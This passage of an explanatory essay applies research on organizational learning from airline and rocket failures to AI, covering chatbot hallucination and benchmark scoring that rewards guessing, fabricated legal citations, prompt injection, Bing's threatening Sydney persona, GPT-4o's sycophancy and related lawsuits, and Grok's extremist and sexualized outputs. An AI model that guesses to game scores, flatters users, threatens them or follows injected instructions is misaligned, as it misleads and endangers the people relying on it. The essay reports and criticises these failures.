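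Haunschild and Sullivan therefore compared airlines with one another. They examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American carriers between 1983 and 1997 to see whether an airline improved more after failures with many different causes or with similar ones. The NTSB defines an accident as an event involving a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and an incident as a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. Fatal accidents were too rare to model separately, so the study is mostly about failures short of catastrophe.

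Two people read each report and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error or poor maintenance. Haunschild and Sullivan then calculated how diverse the causes were with the formula −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores zero. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10, although both had three causes. For each airline and year, they compared the diversity of the previous three years' causes with the rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, controlling for other influences on that rate.

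Airlines whose earlier failures had more varied causes later had lower accident rates. The researchers think repeated, similar failures encourage people to blame the pilot, while dissimilar ones force them to look for deeper causes. An airline executive told them about a pilot at his company who took off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year, the company's mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The events seemed unrelated until the airline investigated both and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had led the pilot and the mechanics to rush. The airline began double-loop learning when it questioned that emphasis, whereas fixing either error alone would have been single-loop learning.

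The benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which serve a narrow range of markets and are simpler organizations. Generalist airlines improved through other companies' experience and better technology instead. Haunschild and Sullivan had predicted this gap, reasoning that complex organizations already have more varied information than they can use, and that office politics and hierarchy hinder honest inquiry. If the same holds for AI, a developer that sells chatbots, coding agents and search to hundreds of millions of people may learn less from its own failures than one would expect from its size, and may depend more on hearing about other developers' failures.

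These are correlations, and airlines with diverse causes may have differed from the others in ways the controls didn't cover. But the diversity measure predicted later accidents better than a simple count of causes, which is some evidence that variety itself matters.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organizations that launch rockets into orbit. They compared how well each organization's past failures and past successes predicted the results of its later launches. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much they learned also depended on the size of the failure and the organization's prior experience. The greater learning from failures fits the shuttle's history, since NASA redesigned the booster joint only after it lost Challenger. It is less encouraging for near misses, because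 an organization that records a near miss as a success may learn less from it.

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued in 2015 that organizations alternate between learning from failures and forgetting the lessons. In their account, an organization focuses on safety after a serious error, then shifts its attention back to other goals as time passes without another. NASA did this between the Challenger and Columbia accidents. If so, an organization is safest just after it has repaired a failure, and should be worried by a long period without one. A reporting system like ASRS may slow the forgetting because it provides a steady flow of reports about small failures even when there are no crashes.

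### Whether AI developers have what airlines had

Airlines and rocket makers could learn from failures partly because aircraft and rocket designs changed slowly. Many airlines flew the Boeing 727 for decades, and every crew that landed on runway 12 at Dulles used the same approach, so a lesson from one flight applied to the next. Haunschild and Sullivan's model worked best when they counted three years of past failures and gave the oldest a third of the weight of the newest. Three years covers several generations of AI models. Lessons about a particular AI model's behavior may stop applying within months, but lessons about procedure, such as how to isolate a test from the internet, should last longer. Developers have most to gain from sharing the lessons about procedure.

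Both industries could also count their failures. A rocket either reaches its intended orbit or does not, and the NTSB has a legal definition of an accident and records of how many flights took off. AI has no agreed definition of an incident, and it is unclear what total to use in calculating a rate. Users who receive a false answer may never find out. METR's count of cheating changed with the detection method, though developers can recount from their saved transcripts.

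Rival airlines had reasons to help one another. They used the same airports and controllers, and a confusing clearance could kill any of their crews. According to NASA, most airlines' own reporting programmes now support passing their data to ASRS. Lessons still did not always spread. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways had recommended a change to a part of the Concorde in 1995, and that investigators of Air France's Concorde crash in 2000 found that Air France had never made it. AI developers face common dangers too, but an honest account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it, and developers compete on their training methods. There are also so few developers that a detailed report about the training of one advanced model might identify its author even without a name, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands.

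Investigators' independence may be the easiest of these conditions to copy, because it depends more on law and money than on technology. The NTSB could fault the FAA by name because it did not answer to the FAA, and pilots trusted NASA because it could not punish them. Barkett and colleagues propose AI counterparts to both bodies, including an investigator that publishes its findings in full and can get access without a developer's cooperation. Except in the case of automated vehicles, AI developers still mostly investigate their own failures and decide how much to publish. United did the same in October 1974, when it investigated promptly and in good faith and concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA.

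## Hallucination: from defect to accepted property of chatbots

Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, a failure that AI researchers call hallucination. Developers knew about it before the first popular chatbot was released, and outsiders have counted its effects in courts and scientific journals. In November 2022 a company withdrew a product because of it, but a year later the response was a line of small print.

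### From withdrawal to small print

On 15 November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists. Researchers soon showed that it wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense and cited papers that did not exist, and Meta took the demo down within three days. About two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had the same defect. OpenAI listed it as a limitation in the announcement, warning that the model "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The two decisions do not prove that the standard had dropped in those two weeks, because Meta had offered Galactica as an aid to science, where an invented reference does more harm than in casual conversation. But people were soon using ChatGPT for work in which references matter.

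*Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, was the first widely known case in which lawyers relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such rulings, counts ten made-up cases in the brief, which two lawyers filed. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and misled the court. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison expected the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but later called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). By the end of 2025 Charlotin had found 712 decisions about hallucinated content, about 90 percent of them from that year,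 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

OpenAI changed the warning under ChatGPT's text box over the same period. In early 2023, the company warned users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". By the end of that year, the warning read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information", and OpenAI later shortened the advice to "Check important info". Google and Anthropic put similar lines under their own chatbots. The later wording presents mistakes as a general property of the product rather than a specific defect, and makes users responsible for catching them.

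Companies that sell AI to lawyers at first made bolder promises. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, on the grounds that its tool drew on a database of real law. Researchers then found that legal tools that search for sources before answering hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, figures that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. Charlotin argues in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* that after this, vendors could hardly claim that search had solved the problem. According to beSpacific's summary of his article (2026), most vendors had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly. His database lists LexisNexis products as the tool in two American cases from April 2026, which together involved ten invented citations, although courts do not always establish which tool produced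 an error.

### Why a model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to the way developers train and test models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked one advanced model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Even if every sentence in the collection were true, the model would still have to distinguish true sentences it had never seen from false ones that looked just as plausible. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a yes-or-no task. They mix true statements with an equal number of false ones, and count the model as accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that a model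 which sorts statements badly must also write false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false answers, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is about half a percent. The lower bound on the model's rate of false birthdays is therefore just under twice its sorting error.

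Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, which is why models seldom misspell words, but strangers' birthdays follow no pattern. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20 percent wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed by counting what it contained only once.

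Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Developers could use the later stages of training to teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by awarding one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

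Under the usual scoring, a model that is 30 percent sure of an answer should guess, because a guess earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model should decline to answer. Declining is the better choice at any penalty above three-sevenths of a point. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question that the model should answer only if it is more than *t* sure, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point at *t* = 0.5 and three points at *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints two, which does not fit its own formula). With a three-point penalty, the same guess earns 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 on average.

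The scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and have 30 percent confidence in their best answer to each of the other 40, but only one model guesses on those 40.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 44 |

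Under the usual scoring, the model that gives 28 false answers wins by 12 points.

This is close to the root cause of reward hacking. The common response to hallucination has been to add separate tests for it, some of which penalize errors. In Argyris's terms, that is single-loop learning, because the main tests still reward guesses. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how it scores the main tests, which would be double-loop learning. Their diagnosis is comfortable for a developer because it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole field shares, although each company chooses what its own training rewards. But the table also shows why a company might hesitate to change alone, since being more honest would lower its place in the rankings.

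### Whether the scoring has changed

Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, but they suspected that it too could rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing falsehoods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that none of four older, widely used tests, covering general knowledge, common sense, programming and school arithmetic, gave credit for declining to answer. The arithmetic test is also used as training material, so a model in training can earn nothing for admitting that it cannot solve a problem. One exception is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the firm Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, which deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Developers rarely publish the rewards they use in training, so outsiders cannot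 easily tell whether those rewards now favour declining over answering wrongly.

Researchers have shown how to train a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold set in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that subtract a fixed penalty for each wrong answer during training. One of them, TruthRL, used a penalty of one point, which teaches a model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure, whether the question is about trivia or a drug dose. Another trained a separate model for each penalty. The new method trains a single model to handle different thresholds, and its developers report that the model largely kept its general abilities.

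Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized may do little if the model has not been trained to respond to the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering very difficult questions even when the penalty for errors was raised far above the possible gain. New scoring would therefore expose guessing, but developers would still have to train models to stop doing it.

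### Falling rates and rising counts

The newest models, however, have almost stopped making the mistake that embarrassed the lawyers in *Mata*. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, of 50 behaviours that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts gave 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, the prompts that had originally revealed each behaviour. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that did not exist. Nearly half of the 50 behaviours had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers described them. This gives some support to the industry's usual promise that the next version will fix a failure.

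The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed. It used prompts that developers could have read in the original papers, and it tested whether cited sources exist, which is an easier test to pass than whether they support the claim. Hicks, who writes for a non-profit that publishes court records, reports that in tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Such briefs cite real cases, so checking that the cases exist will not catch the error.

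Models seem to have improved a good deal while most existing tests stayed as they were, which is some evidence against Kalai and colleagues' claim that only a change in the scoring of those tests could solve the problem. Search may account for much of the improvement, since a model can look up whether a paper exists. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but point out that a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing. If they are right, errors should persist where looking things up is hard, and the legal briefs fit that prediction. If they are wrong, those errors should also fade without any change in the scoring.

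Invented references have become more common in published science. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers from the physical sciences, engineering and computing. Software compared the titles with publication databases and flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026). Two experts examined 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8 percent were fictitious. The share of papers with a suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. The software checked only references with a digital identifier, so it would have missed fakes without one, and the researchers could not establish that AI had produced every fake. In medicine and the life sciences, the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 to one in 277, according to Korea JoongAng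 Daily's *False citing*.

Topaz thinks the likely reason is that more people are using language models, including old ones. Wider use could outweigh improvements in the models. For example, if 5 percent of 1,000 documents written with AI contain an invented source, there are 50 bad documents. If people write 10,000 and the rate falls to 1 percent, there are 100.

The court figures are harder to interpret. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. This running total rises even when new cases slow, as they did in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better models and tools, but the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow as he finds more decisions. He had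 712 cases at the end of 2025 and has 1,390 from 2026, which add up to 2,102, so he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since.

Other counts show no slowdown. A British barrister's list of confirmed and suspected cases grew from 76 at the start of September (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) to 100 eight weeks later (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Canadian courts and tribunals issued 104 decisions involving AI-invented case law in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

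These counts cover only what judges noticed and wrote about. Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged, and he states that he does not track all fake citations. Vaquill, a legal data company, reports that many entries record a warning but no penalty, and that people representing themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries it counted in October. Nobody can calculate a rate from the count, because the number of filings written with AI is unknown. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", and he has little commercial reason to play the problem down, since he has developed a program that checks references.

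### Normalization or a managed risk

This history can be read as a version of the cycle Vaughan described at NASA. OpenAI released its product while acknowledging the defect, no disaster followed, and its competitors did the same. The warning that a chatbot "can make mistakes" also sets no limit on how often it may be wrong, since it would be equally true of a chatbot that was wrong once a year or every minute. Before approving another flight, Thiokol at least calculated how much of an O-ring could burn away.

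The small print leaves users to correct errors, and courts have endorsed this for lawyers. In 2026 a federal appeals court held that lawyers must verify their citations "no matter the tools attorneys use", in a passage quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). The rule is sensible for lawyers, but it imposes no duty on developers. Like the nurse who borrowed linen from another unit, a lawyer who finds and deletes an invented case fixes the immediate problem, but the developer may never learn that anything went wrong.

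One reason to call this tolerance reasonable is that chatbots now invent fewer references than they did, whereas NASA accepted more damage to its joints over the years. Citations are also easy to check. The non-profit for which Hicks writes offers a free tool that matches them against more than 18 million real ones. A fast assistant that is occasionally wrong can be well worth using if someone reliably catches its errors, and many courts have become stricter about requiring this. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a New York case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking it himself, and he filed more fake citations after the court questioned him. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered nearly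 $39,000 in fees and costs.

The courts are not consistent, however. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the majority in another federal appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care after he submitted what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". In one review of Canadian cases, 77 percent ended in a warning or no recorded sanction. Most of those involved people without a lawyer, for whom leniency may be fair. In science, authors and reviewers are supposed to check references, but the growing number of fake ones in print shows that many do not.

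Better data could settle much of this. Researchers could draw a random sample of court filings, as Topaz's team did with papers, and estimate how many involved AI. If invented citations per AI-assisted document were falling, the rising totals would reflect wider use, and tolerance would look reasonable. If the rate were rising even though the models had improved, people would have to be checking less, as we would expect if these errors were becoming normalized. The audit should also count real sources that do not support the claims they are cited for, because a fall in invented cases means little if misdescribed ones replace them.

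Developers could supply the other half of the evidence by stating before a release how often a model may be wrong in a given use, and holding back any model that exceeds the limit. An organization that is managing a risk can usually say how much of it is too much. It would also accept fewer errors in medical advice than in film recommendations, but the same disclaimer now covers both. Judging by what is public so far, the courts come closest to managing the risk, since they have kept their standard for legal briefs and punish some of those who fall short of it. Developers have improved their models' output, but outsiders have little evidence that developers have changed what they reward.

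### Rehberger on prompt injection

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies were coming to accept prompt injection in the same way. In a prompt injection, instructions are hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Rehberger's essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison quotes at length, applies Vaughan's idea to this weakness. Rehberger observes that companies increasingly let models take consequential actions based on untrusted material. Because nothing usually goes wrong, they relax their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". In his view they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

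Willison shares the worry, and asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm. The defence of tolerance is weaker for such attacks than for hallucination. An average error rate gives some idea of how often a chatbot will invent a citation, but an attacker will deliberately look for the one case in a thousand where the model fails. A person can also check a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but when an agent acts on hidden instructions, there may be nothing to check until it has acted.

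## GPT-4o and Grok: repairs to chatbot behaviour and what recurred

Chatbots can also fail suddenly, when their whole manner changes and users notice within days. In February 2023 Microsoft began public tests of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model and sometimes called itself Sydney, and in long conversations it threatened users. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, then gradually relaxed the limit. Shorter conversations made threats less likely, but the limit did not change the training that had produced them.

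The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Bing's chatbot, Sydney, threatened to kill people and report them to the police, but the threats were funny because it had no means of doing either. People who already feared such systems could see a warning in the threats. By Gwern's account, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, saw a bug that was easy to patch. Both had the same facts, and the lack of harm did not settle who was right.

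Gwern also claims that the behaviour returned despite the patches. Later models were trained on web pages that quoted Sydney's conversations, and he reports that some took on a similar persona, most strikingly an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. His evidence is a handful of anecdotes, and he expects sceptics to answer that users' prompts led the models into it. If he is right, coverage of the first failure helped to cause later ones at other companies, and limiting conversation length could not have prevented them.

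### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

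In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin". The second, on 2 May, explained how the problem arose. When OpenAI updates a model, it scores the model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. The April update made several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

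An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weighting could do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

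OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process included no test for it. Some expert testers said the update felt slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. The usual tests looked good, and OpenAI released the update because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

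That trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just trained the model on those ratings. A model trained for approval should do well on a test of approval whether or not its answers are better. The testers' unease did not have this flaw, but they could not quantify it. Like NASA's contractor before the Challenger launch, they were in effect left to prove that going ahead was unsafe.

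OpenAI admitted it had made the wrong call and committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely and user trials look good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. Willison, who had criticised OpenAI's first account, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

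The rollback was single-loop learning. The new launch rule was double-loop learning, at least on paper, but outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI follows it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was meant to compare what OpenAI said about sycophancy with what it did, but it relied on publicly reported information. OpenAI also kept the assumption that what users like is a good guide to how a chatbot should behave. It said it would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but someone who comes to rely on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for months.

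### The lawsuits and GPT-4o's retirement

The lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that the April update may have been only the most visible part of the problem. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. In August his parents sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In November two legal groups filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. These suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative. This account of the November suits comes from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records companies' misconduct, which cites the Associated Press.

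A suit from October 2026 concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died on 12 February 2026, long after the rollback. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her medication and discouraged her from telling her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking", said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, and said that newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention.

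These are allegations, and OpenAI may persuade a court that its chatbot did not cause the deaths. But if the Raine and Wan families are right, GPT-4o was encouraging vulnerable people both before OpenAI released the flattering update and after the company withdrew it. In its post-mortem, OpenAI explained why the model became noticeably worse in late April, but did not examine whether the version it restored was good enough.

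OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it to paying subscribers within days, after many users who were attached to it complained. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026, the day after Wan's death. Bringing it back in August was defensible, since people who depended on it had lost it overnight. But OpenAI's post-mortem had named that dependence as a danger, and the company had again given users' approval more weight than other evidence about the model.

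OpenAI could show whether its later models flatter less by running GPT-4o and each successor on conversations in which a user is mistaken or plans something dangerous, then publishing how often each model goes along with the user. The company's statement about Wan, as Black Enterprise reports it, included no such figures. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that measured the harm done by flattering chatbots, and reports that the Raine case is heading for a jury trial. The trial could bring out internal records that OpenAI left out of its own account, including any warnings its staff gave before the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

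### xAI's explanations for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes an early failure that became public in February 2025. Grok had been naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, and someone at xAI added an instruction to its system prompt to stop this. The company removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

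About three months later, on 14 May, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. One user who posted a picture of a dog received a long reply about the killing of white farmers. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early that morning. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews so that no employee could change a prompt without permission, and set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder, this may have been a side effect of the same modification, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts.

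Outsiders noticed at once that xAI's promise to publish its prompts left a gap, because the company may also steer Grok in ways that a published prompt would not show, such as further training. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. When someone asked for openness about these other methods as well, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

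Grok's next failure came on 8 July, eight weeks after the May incident, when it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, Musk had announced that an update had improved it significantly. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the replies to a code update the night before that had restored discarded instructions. Its engineers tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others told it to be engaging and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremists when it replied to them. xAI apologised, removed the old code, said it had rebuilt the system to prevent further abuse, and published the new prompt.

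This explanation was more detailed than the one in May, and it shows why the May repairs fell short. In May, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change and tightened its rules against such changes, but by its own description the harmful instructions in July came in with an ordinary code update. The update stayed live for 16 hours, although round-the-clock monitoring was supposed to let the company respond quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI said on 8 July it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that its earlier safeguards had not done so reliably. The company identified the sentences that caused Grok's harmful replies but did not explain why nobody had tested the update for such replies before releasing it.

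The third major failure came five and a half months later. From late December 2025, people on X could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it produce a sexualized version. Many of the victims were women and some were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. X at first placed responsibility on its users, and in early January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

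X restricted image generation in the second week of January and announced a broader repair on 14 January. DW (2026) quotes the company as saying that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X would also block users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Under the second restriction, a woman's protection therefore depended on where the person using Grok was.

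X had closed only one route to the sexualized images, and the failure recurred within a day. On 15 January the separate Grok app and website were still producing realistic nude images of real people, including in Britain, according to reports collected by Futurism (2026). Reuters also found that Grok kept making sexualized images when users told it that the people shown had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026).

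The South African replies, the praise for Hitler and the sexualized images are different kinds of output, and it would be unfair to treat each as a repeat of the one before. But all three reached the public because xAI changed Grok without first catching an obvious danger. One likely reason is that few people were checking for such dangers. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the *Washington Post*, that say Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of monthly users. She concludes that xAI had removed safeguards or never built them, because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. Her article is an opinion piece, and some of its evidence comes from lawsuits against the company. Still, a shortage of safety staff would explain all three failures better than separate explanations that blame an unauthorised employee, old code and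 misbehaving users.

### Regulators and the European ban

Governments did little after the first two of these failures. In July 2025 Poland turned to the European Commission over Grok's insults to its politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative (2025). Governments responded more strongly to the images. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the "avalanche" of them "shocking" and opened an investigation, as SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports. The European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

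Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January 2026 and can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. In October it was still deciding whether X had broken the law, but it had already obtained some repairs. Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and X closed the gap. It had no power to investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, but the company restricted that app too after talks with Ofcom. Ofcom obtained these concessions as an outsider, but unlike X's users or the victims, it had legal powers to demand information about how X assessed its risks.

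The European investigation was also still open in December. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, none of which mentioned Grok. In one, X described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a low risk. X seems to have decided that the assessment did not have to cover its chatbot. Vergnolle argues that it did, because Grok is either part of X or closely tied to it, and that a duty to assess risks is worth little if a company can choose which of its services to include.

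On 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the images first spread, the EU began to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Providers may not offer a system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or detection of abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. The ban puts much of the responsibility on the company that built the tool, whereas X's first response had put it on whoever typed the prompt.

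The ban raises the legal standard, but it is too early to know whether authorities will enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. The guidelines on what the ban requires are still a draft, open for comment until January 2027. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the one that already applied to X. She has a point about X, but the ban also covers a small company that sells a single app, while the Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks falls on the largest platforms.

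### "Fixed in the next version"

OpenAI answered the Wan family, correctly, that the case involved an older version. Its answer shows how replacing versions quickly can block learning. When a company attributes a failure to one version of its product and withdraws that version, the failure stops and the matter seems closed, but the people and rules that allowed the release remain in place for the next one.

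Companies also replace models faster than outsiders can investigate them. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT eight months before the Wan family sued, and five months before Digitalic reported that the Raine case was on its way to a jury. If a court explains in 2027 what GPT-4o did wrong, OpenAI can reply that it no longer offers that model in ChatGPT. The finding would be far more useful if it covered how OpenAI decides that a model is ready for release.

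The defence of this practice is that newer models often improve, and the analysis of 50 chatbot behaviours described in the previous section gives that some support. Withdrawing a bad version also protects people sooner than any inquiry could. If OpenAI had waited for a full explanation before rolling back its April update, hundreds of millions of people would have kept talking to the flattering model.

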